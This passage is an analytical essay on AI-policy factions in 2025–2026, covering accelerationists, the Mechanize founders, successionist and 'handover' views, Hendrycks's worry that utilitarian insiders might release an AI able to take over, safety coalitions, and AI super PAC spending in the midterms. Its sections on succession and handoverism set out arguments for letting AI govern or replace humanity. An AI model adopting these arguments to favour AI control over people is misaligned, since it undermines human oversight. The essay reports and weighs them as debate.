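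By late 2026 Vitalik Buterin was worried about the safety community as well. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises the blogger Scott Alexander, whom he had admired since his teens. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the idea that employees who think their company is endangering the world should quit and warn the public. Alexander opposes it because he wants to leave room for a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the lead to make it safe.

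Buterin compares this with the openly nationalist hopes of an American entrepreneur and finds the two plans almost identical in practice. Both groups believe they are the good guys and must get there first. He thinks, with only medium confidence, that the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from "large-coalition" thinking, which looks for terms that very different people could accept, to "small-coalition" thinking. This suggests that asking possible allies whose agreement they think they need before they act is more useful than asking whether they like speed.

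### Did the safety community create its own opponents?

Ngo argued in 2024 that the safety community had helped turn e/acc from a set of anonymous jokers into an organised political force. He thought the community's hostility to open models, which anyone can download and run, was a significant cause and perhaps the biggest, since a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. As evidence, he cited flags on which e/acc dared the government to "come and take" people's AI chips, and serious libertarians he knew who had moved towards the accelerationists because of SB 1047.

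SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot shut down copies it has given away. Legislators narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A critic replied that people who passionately want fast progress would have organised against any regulation, whatever the safety community had said about open models. Ngo answered that Silicon Valley's plentiful enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into a politics with no particular view on AI, like that of the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy. Asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of anything easy to point to. He relied mostly on impressions from being one of the few people with friends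 in both communities.

Opposition to open models probably broadened the accelerationist coalition, but there is little evidence for the strongest version of Ngo's claim, that it created the coalition. The order of events counts against that version. Verdon and others started e/acc in 2022, and Andreessen published his manifesto, which attacked caution about AI in general, months before SB 1047 was introduced. The investors who later put money into elections also stood to lose from almost any binding rule on AI companies. Ngo is more convincing about the libertarians, who had no financial stake and might have stayed neutral.

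Ngo's practical advice doesn't depend on his being right about the history. He suggested that safety advocates stop trying to cover every possible route to disaster, since closing off the last 20% creates most of the hostility. In his view, people who mainly expect a catastrophe to come from large companies or governments should leave open models alone. One reader objected that Meta, itself a large company, was the biggest supplier of such models and had just released one that rivalled the best closed systems. If open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, ignoring them means ignoring a risk that is much more than remote.

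### Mechanize and the people who left Epoch AI

The community faced a hard case in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal was to automate the entire economy as soon as possible. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. It had received grants from Open Philanthropy, and safety advocates often used its figures.

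Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces for AI agents. An agent might get an inbox, some files and a task that a real employee would do, and an automatic grader would score the result. Reinforcement learning would then make the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The company thought this training would fix the weaknesses that kept AI out of most jobs, such as unreliability and trouble with long plans. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), it would start with white-collar work, which needs no robots.

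Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large" because employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Sellers of AI workers should not expect to collect that much, because competition would push the price of automated work far below the wages it replaced, and much of the saving would go to employers and customers. But the $60 trillion is a fair measure of what workers have at stake.

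Besiroglu said that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in the jobs AI could not do. Even if wages fell, he told TechCrunch, people would also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The first answer fits partial automation better than the complete automation Mechanize was aiming for. The second is weak if the goal is broad human empowerment, because rents and dividends go to people who own property, and everyone else would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour. One effective altruist pointed out that people who own land or capital but whose work has no value are tempting targets, because the powerful gain more by taking their property than by trading with them.

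The company's investors included Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, who had backed Aschenbrenner's fund. An effective altruist who had invested defended the company on the movement's forum, saying he was far more worried about the "geniuses in a data center" that he thought Altman and Amodei were pursuing than about economically useful AI. Other forum members doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the automation of AI research.

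### The complaint about safety money

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor" in a reply that Dyos quotes. Another person thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable models. Critics objected that donors had paid for these researchers' training, knowledge and reputations to make AI safer, and that the researchers were now using those to make AI more powerful.

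Barnett denied this in detail:

- He said he had never taken money meant for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up.
- Mechanize was a new company with its own funding.
- It did not plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools from the founders' earlier jobs.
- He owed past donors no permanent loyalty to their views.

The best defence of Barnett came from another forum member, who pointed out that he had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years. He could hardly betray a cause he had openly disagreed with all along. His promise about tools is harder to judge because, as a critic noticed, the word "meaningful" left room for some use. The founders also kept what they had learned from years of studying AI trends, which presumably helped them decide that this business was worth starting.

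Several people thought the founders might owe donors something, though not permanent loyalty. One compared the case to changing sides soon after being paid for your work, which many people would object to even if no contract forbade it. He would not have blamed Barnett, but he didn't want others to conclude that no such duty exists. He also raised the case of Epoch itself, which in early 2023 had raised money to last until September 2025. If its views had changed in the meantime, it might have owed donors an offer to return the unspent money. However, the donors had wanted forecasts and data, and had received them.

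Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, defended Mechanize, which made the question more awkward. He wrote that on balance he favoured faster AI development. He worried little about a violent AI takeover, but did worry about power concentration and about people slowly losing their influence. He also admitted to a selfish motive: some of his older relatives might live to benefit if explosive growth came in ten years rather than twenty. Sevilla stressed that these were his own opinions and that Epoch's staff held many different ones. He had started the group to learn more about AI risk, and had become more sceptical as he learned.

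Donors who want honest forecasts have to accept that possibility. Hiring only people who already agree about the danger makes the forecasts weaker evidence, but some staff hired from a wider range of views may take what they know to an AI company. Sevilla noted that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, a scenario that warns of an AI takeover, relied heavily on Epoch's work. One critic called Mechanize "a major burning of the commons" because donors would now be warier of funding forecasters with unorthodox opinions. Of the harms critics claimed, this would last the longest, and it could happen even if the founders had betrayed no one.

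### Whether an accelerationist can be an effective altruist

Barnett continued to call himself an effective altruist. He still believed in using evidence to improve the world, choosing problems by their size, and giving equal weight to foreigners and other species. He disagreed with the community only about whether to slow AI down, a question he thought it had turned into a "sacred" value. He said some of the reactions resembled those of a cult, though he later conceded that this language had not helped.

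His defenders replied that effective altruism is a method for doing good and that sincere people can use it to reach opposite conclusions. Others thought that founding a company changed things. One said that a philosopher may argue that existence is bad on the whole, but society still stops serial killers. The comparison is extreme, but it distinguishes being free to hold a view from being free to act on it at everyone else's risk.

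An Anthropic employee on the forum objected to comparing Mechanize with Anthropic, because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well and Mechanize made few such claims. Under this argument, membership in the community depends on intentions. If it depended on effects, Anthropic would be harder to accept than Mechanize, because it had already built some of the world's most capable models when Mechanize had only just announced itself. A community that welcomes Anthropic's staff and excludes Barnett has to believe that good motives make a large difference to what a company does.

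The sanctions were mild. Critics insulted the founders, voted down some of Barnett's comments and talked of withholding even implicit support, though it was unclear what that would mean. One reader asked others not to downvote his defence below zero because it deserved a hearing. Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody could expel him. Epoch publicly wished the departing founders well. Elmore's place in the movement came into question almost as much as Barnett's. People who disliked her language called her a fringe figure, even though she had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written one of the forum's most influential posts.

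### What successionists want

The dispute over Mechanize was mainly about means, but Barnett also has unusual views about who should control the future. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that AI systems that do not share their makers' goals will probably still be conscious and use human moral concepts. He would be happy to give them legal rights and some control of the future, as people do with children who grow up to disagree with them. Sharing control falls short of successionism, which accepts that AI could replace humanity altogether.

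People often run several positions on this subject together:

| Position | What its holders want | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for AI welfare | To avoid mistreating AI systems that may have feelings | People can stay in charge |
| Handoverism | To give a very powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's direction | People may live well but no longer decide |
| Successionism | To let AI hold the future in humanity's place | People may die out or survive as a remnant |
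| Accelerationism | To develop AI as fast as possible | Most holders expect people to benefit, though some accept replacement |

Concern for AI welfare especially needs to be distinguished from support for AI succession. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists both AI welfare and human power concentration as neglected problems, and a person can consistently work on both. Protecting AIs' welfare doesn't require putting them in charge, just as laws against animal cruelty don't give animals control of the government.

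The best argument for successionism starts from what makes a life valuable. Most answers name something general, such as happiness, love or curiosity. If value depends on one of those, a silicon being could in principle have more of it than any human. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* concludes that anyone who says what determines value has admitted that replacing humans might be best. He thinks many versions of successionism are obviously bad and that irreversible steps need great care, but that it is too early to rule out every version.

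In *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to say which AI successors would be good enough. He asks whether they would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals or something closer to a hive mind, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. Any capable AI would study physics, because physics is useful for almost every goal, but it might have no use for music. Alexander's conditions rule out many possible successors, and nobody yet knows how to test whether an AI is conscious.

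Other successionists care less about feelings. Verdon wants more intelligence in the universe and sees attachment to the human form as a restriction. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and people should not resist it. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Tegmark's account in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on that idea, where former congressman Brad Carson insisted that AI could simply be a tool for people.

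### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks thinks people like Verdon attract too much attention. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues the greater danger comes from total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering across all beings that can feel. They are kinder than the accelerationists and, in his view, more numerous among the people who run AI development.

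Suppose the available energy could support either ten billion people with a wellbeing of one each, or a trillion digital minds with a wellbeing of ten each. Total wellbeing would be ten billion with the people and ten trillion with the digital minds, so a utilitarian who maximizes the sum would choose the digital minds. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries", and they discuss a compromise that gives the minds 99.99% of resources and leaves humans 0.01%. In this example, leaving humans that share would reduce the total by about a ten-thousandth, which looks like a loss a utilitarian could easily accept.

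Hendrycks replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely. In the same example, raising the chance of the digital future by one percentage point is worth 100 billion, ten times the value of the human population, so a strict utilitarian would accept the certain death of everyone alive for that one point. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control. Utilitarian employees might see this as a terrible waste of future happiness and release an AI that could take over.

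He has some evidence that people think this way. He cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, guesses that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally better, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Lanier, a critic of the technology industry whom Futurism cites, also believes successionists are few but influential.

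Hendrycks wants governments to keep utilitarian "insider threats" from guiding AI development once AI can do most of the research. This is the weakest part of his essay, because a government that screens researchers for their moral philosophy could use that power against anyone whose values it disliked. Companies can reasonably fire somebody who plans to release a dangerous system. Strict controls on who can release a model would protect the public from utilitarians, accelerationists and thieves without anyone having to examine their beliefs.

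### How effective altruists answered Hendrycks

Readers on the movement's forum took the essay more seriously than most attacks on effective altruism. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* opens by praising it as well informed, but one commenter pointed out that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian could want people to stay in control because AI systems may feel nothing, or may suffer. In the invented example, if the digital minds were as likely to be miserable as happy, their expected total would be zero, and a utilitarian would prefer the ten billion people.

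The commenter also accused Hendrycks of rejecting impartiality just because he disliked where it led, and argued that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Hendrycks's own alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. It allows a parent to care more for their child than for a stranger, and humans to care more for humanity than for AI. Critics asked whether it would also excuse favouring one's own race or sex. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but one critic found that the theory's founding paper gives a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

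The most useful reply about alliances was that successionists need alignment research too. An AI with arbitrary goals would not fill the universe with happy minds, so even someone who wants a digital future should want to know how to give an AI particular goals. Another reader answered that a badly aligned system might still be very good at making itself happy. If the first reply is right, a humanist and a successionist could cooperate on the same technical problem for years and disagree only about how to use the solution, though their cooperation would become dangerous as the work neared completion.

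*Why I am not a successionist* is by a writer who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. If he thought it was high, he writes, he would be very concerned that a large part of the alignment community would prefer a sufficiently good AI to humanity's actual descendants, even if those descendants could spread across the planets more slowly. He rejects that preference, but thinks a worthy successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly certain. A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism* raised the practical objection that "the AI you want isn't the AI you'll get."

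### Williams and the dispute over handing control to AI

By November 2026 the argument had moved from whether AI should replace humans to whether it should govern them. Williams wrote that effective altruism was "too open to handing the future to AI" and that humanists should lead instead. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that support for a handover is mainstream in the movement and especially influential at Anthropic. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and contrasts this with the public, among whom the idea is deeply unpopular. Teslo's estimate cannot be compared with Critch's figure, because a person can want a wise AI to govern without wanting anyone to die.

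Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic supported a handover. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer the opposite from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Jack Despain Zhou, who also opposes a handover, collected similar material in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), including a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by God in a box" and a suggestion by Scott Alexander that people could ask a perfectly wise and benevolent superintelligence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Alexander's suggestion assumes a benevolence that nobody can yet guarantee. The 2023 slide is poor evidence of Anthropic's present plans, although it makes the suspicion easier to understand.

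In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less interested in what Amodei privately believes than in whether the companies' plans would lead to a handover anyway. He thinks most of their leaders know that the public does not want a handover and that it is not a good solution. But he says they have nothing better, and speak vaguely of something democratic in the hope that wiser AI systems will help work out the details. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

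If Mowshowitz is right, a sincere disavowal from Amodei would change little. A company that builds AI far more capable than people, without a workable way for people to stay in charge of it, may hand over control without wanting to. The humanists would then have to judge a potential ally by what it will refuse to build, because its stated goals would be a poor guide. Tegmark, for example, proposes developing controllable tools and banning AI that nobody can control. An accelerationist who wants AI only for medicine and prosperity could accept much of that proposal.

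## The case for a broad public coalition

AI companies, security officials and accelerationists have money or power, but few of them want governments to halt work on the most capable models. A growing part of the AI safety community is therefore looking for allies among voters, starting with people who already oppose corporate power for reasons other than AI.

Supporters of a broad coalition argue that any rule strict enough to make a catastrophe much less likely would cost AI companies a great deal, so the companies will fight it. Safety advocates can't count on outspending them, but politicians also respond to votes. Hardly anyone, however, chooses a candidate based on extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group put existential risk last among its worries about AI. A mass movement would therefore have to include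 people who care more about jobs, children, surveillance or a data centre near the local school.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that such worries are symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that a group of unaccountable investors and executives is gathering enormous power. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the groups with organised supporters will shape the law.

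The AI safety community has had little practice building broad public coalitions. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. For years many members had avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. By 2026 the race was well under way, so avoiding publicity could no longer prevent it.

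### The split with AI ethics researchers

The most obvious allies were AI ethics researchers, who focused on the harms AI was already causing. They had criticised AI companies for years, and some had suffered for it. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others. The paper called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them.

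Many ethics researchers thought that talk of superintelligence advertised the companies' products and distracted people from harm already happening. Many safety researchers thought that bias, however unjust, mattered far less than extinction. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, its letter cited the parrots paper. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors publicly rejected the letter, saying that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were doing to people now. They also wanted regulation, but they did not want to pursue it with the institute.

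That same month Gideon Futerman, who had worked on the politics of solar geoengineering, proposed that the two communities treat most AI harms as one problem. He saw the root cause as a few companies' power to make decisions that affect everyone, without oversight. If language models only parrot their training data, he argued, these companies are using the promise of superintelligence to excuse the damage their products do, and if superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's life. His remedy in either case was to slow or stop their research, deflate the hype and let the public decide what they may build.

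Earlier attempts to reconcile the two groups had mostly focused on cooperation in research. Futerman wanted a political coalition whose members could go on disagreeing about the science. He pointed out that fairly small coalitions had held back geoengineering, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. He wanted to restrict research as well as product releases, because research brings a company the money and influence it needs to release products later.

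Futerman's account fits the companies better than it fits every danger from AI. A democratic government with perfect oversight could still lose control of a superintelligent system if nobody knew how to align it. A ban on training larger models would not help someone wrongly denied welfare payments by a small, old algorithm. But a coalition only needs to agree on its next step, and people worried about either problem could support making companies disclose what they build and prove that it is safe.

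Some critics on the left still call warnings about AI risk "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps companies by exaggerating what their products can do. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) sides against them with Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of grave risks to humanity, and calls for unions and regulators to confront the companies together. New York's democratic socialists agree that the industry is bad but disagree about why (Capelouto, 2026, *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*).

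### Conservatives, churches and unions

Conservatives were largely responsible for the coalition's first big victory. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had led the conservative opposition.

Two months later, speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington attacked AI before an audience close to the Trump administration. Senator Josh Hawley presented it as part of a "transhumanist" project that would take away working people's livelihoods. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who had long taken part in effective altruism, argued that AI could cause human extinction.

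Religious leaders were also taking an interest. In May 2025 Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because AI, like the industrial revolution in Leo XIII's time, threatened human dignity and labour. That month the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting powerful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that nobody could control. Their position is close to Max Tegmark's proposal, though they started from religious beliefs that few AI researchers share.

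In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together in a statement of about 30 words. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

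Bannon and Rice could both sign the statement because it called for one thing and gave no reasons. A signatory could fear extinction, mass unemployment or an offence against God. The demand for public support also fits the goal of broad human empowerment, since it would give people a say even if engineers had solved every technical problem. But the statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure public support, and Bannon and Rice might well disagree about both.

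On the left, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley in February 2026. By September, Zohran Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, was calling the danger "incredibly alarming". In *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, however, Edwards (2026) found him vague about what the city could do.

Unions brought the coalition money and members. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors donated to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that tech workers also fund. But in 2025 the teachers' federation also accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre that trains teachers to use AI, so it isn't purely an opponent of the industry.

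### An appeal from Mamdani's campaign manager

Maya Handa made the fullest case for an anti-corporate alliance in November 2026, in the LessWrong post *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). She told the AI safety community that it was in the same kind of fight against corporate power that the populist left and the labour movement had always led. Mamdani had hired Handa to run his general-election campaign (Stark-Miller, 2025, *Mamdani shakes up campaign staff in pivot from primary to general election*), and she had since become an adviser to Guardrails Alliance.

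She reasoned that any measure that greatly reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the community should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to help when real limits on their power are at stake. She thought Anthropic's image as the good company might be a hollow branding exercise, and called a bill it had circulated "milquetoast". Because she expected the struggle to last for decades, she also wanted safety advocates to support laws against other harms, which would cost the companies money too. These included laws to stop companies from using AI to deny people health benefits or replace workers without compensation.

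Handa is probably right that a company with shareholders will resist rules that stop it selling its main product. But a law that costs AI companies a lot of money doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of extinction. If a town bans a data centre, the company may build it in the next county, and superintelligence could still be legal even if her allies won every local campaign.

Her advice to treat the companies as opponents also goes further than her own side has gone. Guardrails Alliance takes money from people who work in the AI industry, and Anthropic is a major backer of the largest political network that campaigns for safety rules.

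### Leicht's warning about movements

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the people who start a popular movement for AI safety will not be able to steer it. His piece came out just before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

According to Leicht, supporters join a movement for its general ideas and a few specific demands, and feel betrayed when those demands change. But useful demands in AI policy change all the time. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would have had an unworkable programme by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders have no agreed measure to justify a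 new demand. Leicht expects such a movement to cling to old demands or drift towards easier causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

One reader used Leicht's own example, Brexit, to argue against him that a populist movement can survive a change of goals. Much of the coalition that took Britain out of the European Union had reassembled behind the same leader with new demands. The reader admitted that this seldom produces good policy, which was Leicht's main concern.

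Leicht's later essay *The Flood* describes something like the drift he feared. A draft federal law offered gains in safety but would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the draft. The advertisements left out its safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. The group may have been right to oppose the draft. But it is a professional advocacy organisation, so a campaign's message can evidently drift from its purpose even without a mass movement.

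Leicht also warned that organisers could discredit existing support. He thought the moratorium failed because senators believed the public anger was real. A senator cares about 5,000 angry callers mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and those calls are a much weaker sign if a donor paid someone to find the callers. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile newsletter article, soon called Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to infiltrate the right. But donors can fund a campaign group without creating the anger it organises, and the Senate voted before Humans First existed.

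Leicht's other fear was guilt by association. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its name still appeared in the coverage. Transformer argues instead that political organising gives angry people a better option than violence. A few attacks can't settle the question, though the climate movement grew very large without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

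Leicht recommends separate groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists, workers or young people, rather than one movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Separate groups would be harder to capture all at once and would limit the damage when one misbehaved. But they might never unite behind the limits on superintelligence that Leicht's safety-minded readers want most.

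### Allies with unwelcome aims

The argument over Geoffrey Miller's conference speech showed how hard an alliance with the right could be. On LessWrong, one critic quoted posts on X in which Miller called political opponents sociopathic and compared one to a deformed traitor, and said he broke almost any standard the forum might want to defend. Another member accused the forum of using its norms to exclude outsiders, arguing that some of its own leading figures were also rude online. He added that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted the forum's members as allies, and that conservatives had more power to set the terms.

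A sceptic thought the anti-technology conservatives were conspicuous but less powerful within the Republican party than technology investors and foreign policy hawks. He also thought it inconsistent to court national conservatives while shunning AI ethics researchers, who agreed with the safety community on more issues.

*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* says that a broad movement must accept "ideological discomfort". How much discomfort is reasonable depends on what the alliance gives the other side. Signing a statement alongside Bannon does very little to advance his immigration policy. Spending $1 million to elect a senator who favours AI regulation also gives that senator six years of votes on abortion, taxes and everything else. Someone who rejects an ally's other aims can consistently sign the statement but refuse to fund the senator.

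### The dispute over polarisation

Many safety advocates fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did. They argue that once an issue is identified with Democrats, Republican politicians oppose it out of party loyalty, and the cause loses the support of half the country's leaders. *The current AI strategic landscape* warns that a left-right split is almost inevitable and would mean "a lot of trouble". A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement could not influence a right-wing administration, and wanted campaigners to approach Republicans in their own language. This fear is one reason some funders avoid partisan groups.

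The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026). He agreed that a more hostile right would be bad, but thought partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular and prominent. Trump gave way on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan attack, because both policies were unpopular and the attacks hurt him. Republican criticism of Joe Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser border. When Sanders came out against the surveillance camera company Flock, many conservatives said they disliked him but agreed.

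Lovely therefore wants safety groups to recruit anyone with a large audience, and most of the largest political audiences are partisan. He supports funding right-wing groups for the same reason. Trump may be the only person who can halt development of the most advanced AI, and Lovely thinks Trump won't risk hurting the stock market without heavy political pressure.

Lovely's examples are few, and financial markets also pressured Trump over tariffs. Climate change is the best counterexample, because Republican politicians oppose many climate measures that poll well. Lovely could answer that most Americans don't vote on climate. Whether his argument holds for AI therefore depends on how much voters care about the issue, and the midterm elections four weeks earlier provided some evidence about that.

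### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Committees that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that favour safety rules or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Her figures come from a Transformer database that collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats from another tracker, run by the writer Molly White.

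| Network | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding safety rules with support in both parties |
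| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates |

The industry's side spent less, which few people had expected. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. The official record doesn't explain the whole difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In South Carolina's Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million of the network's spending in official filings but $4.8 million in press reports.

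Anthropic's money is also hard to trace. The company gave to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that its gifts not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). But the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single quarter (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). If Anthropic's gifts cover a nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

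The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and Sanders's political group had endorsed him, as The New York Sun's *Bernie Sanders’s Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate* reported. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to effective altruists, noted that the attack advertisements did not mention AI safety. Bores came second, so the industry's side removed an opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending had helped draw attention to AI.

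After that both networks became more cautious. According to Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

### Who won in November

Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage lists for it, including the one for South Carolina's Senate seat, where the Democrat Annie Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Its wins were mostly in safe seats. Public First backed four Democrats who won, including Scott Wiener, who had written California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047. It also backed five Republicans in the races Gage names, and four of them lost.

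Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together concentrated on defeating candidates and reported that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involved ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Voters also sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and state races, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

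### What the results show about cause

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Nearly any group that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have looked powerful that year. If each of the nine targeted Republicans had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13% of the time without the group's help. If each had a 90% chance, all nine would have lost about 39% of the time. Real race results are correlated, which makes it even more likely that all nine would lose.

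Public First offers a better test because it spent money on the same issue for candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost. Gage names 13 candidates whom Public First or Leading the Future backed in November, counting Leading the Future's competitive races and its one notable Democratic winner, Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have predicted 12 of the 13 results correctly. The exception was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who faced an independent. Knowing which network had backed each candidate would have helped much less in predicting the results.

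The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. But one race is weak evidence, and Gomez had nearly lost in 2022.

Groups can also raise their win rate by choosing races with strong allies or weak opponents. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In House races generally, the candidate who spends more wins over 90% of the time, but Fortune (2026) explains that the spending is often a result of the candidate's strength, because strong candidates attract money.

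A researcher could better estimate the campaign's effect by comparing each targeted Republican with Republicans in similar districts where no AI group spent money. If Republicans in those districts lost six points on average and the targets lost nine, the campaign might account for the extra three. The researcher would still have to separate the effect of AI as a subject from the effect of several million dollars of advertising on any subject.

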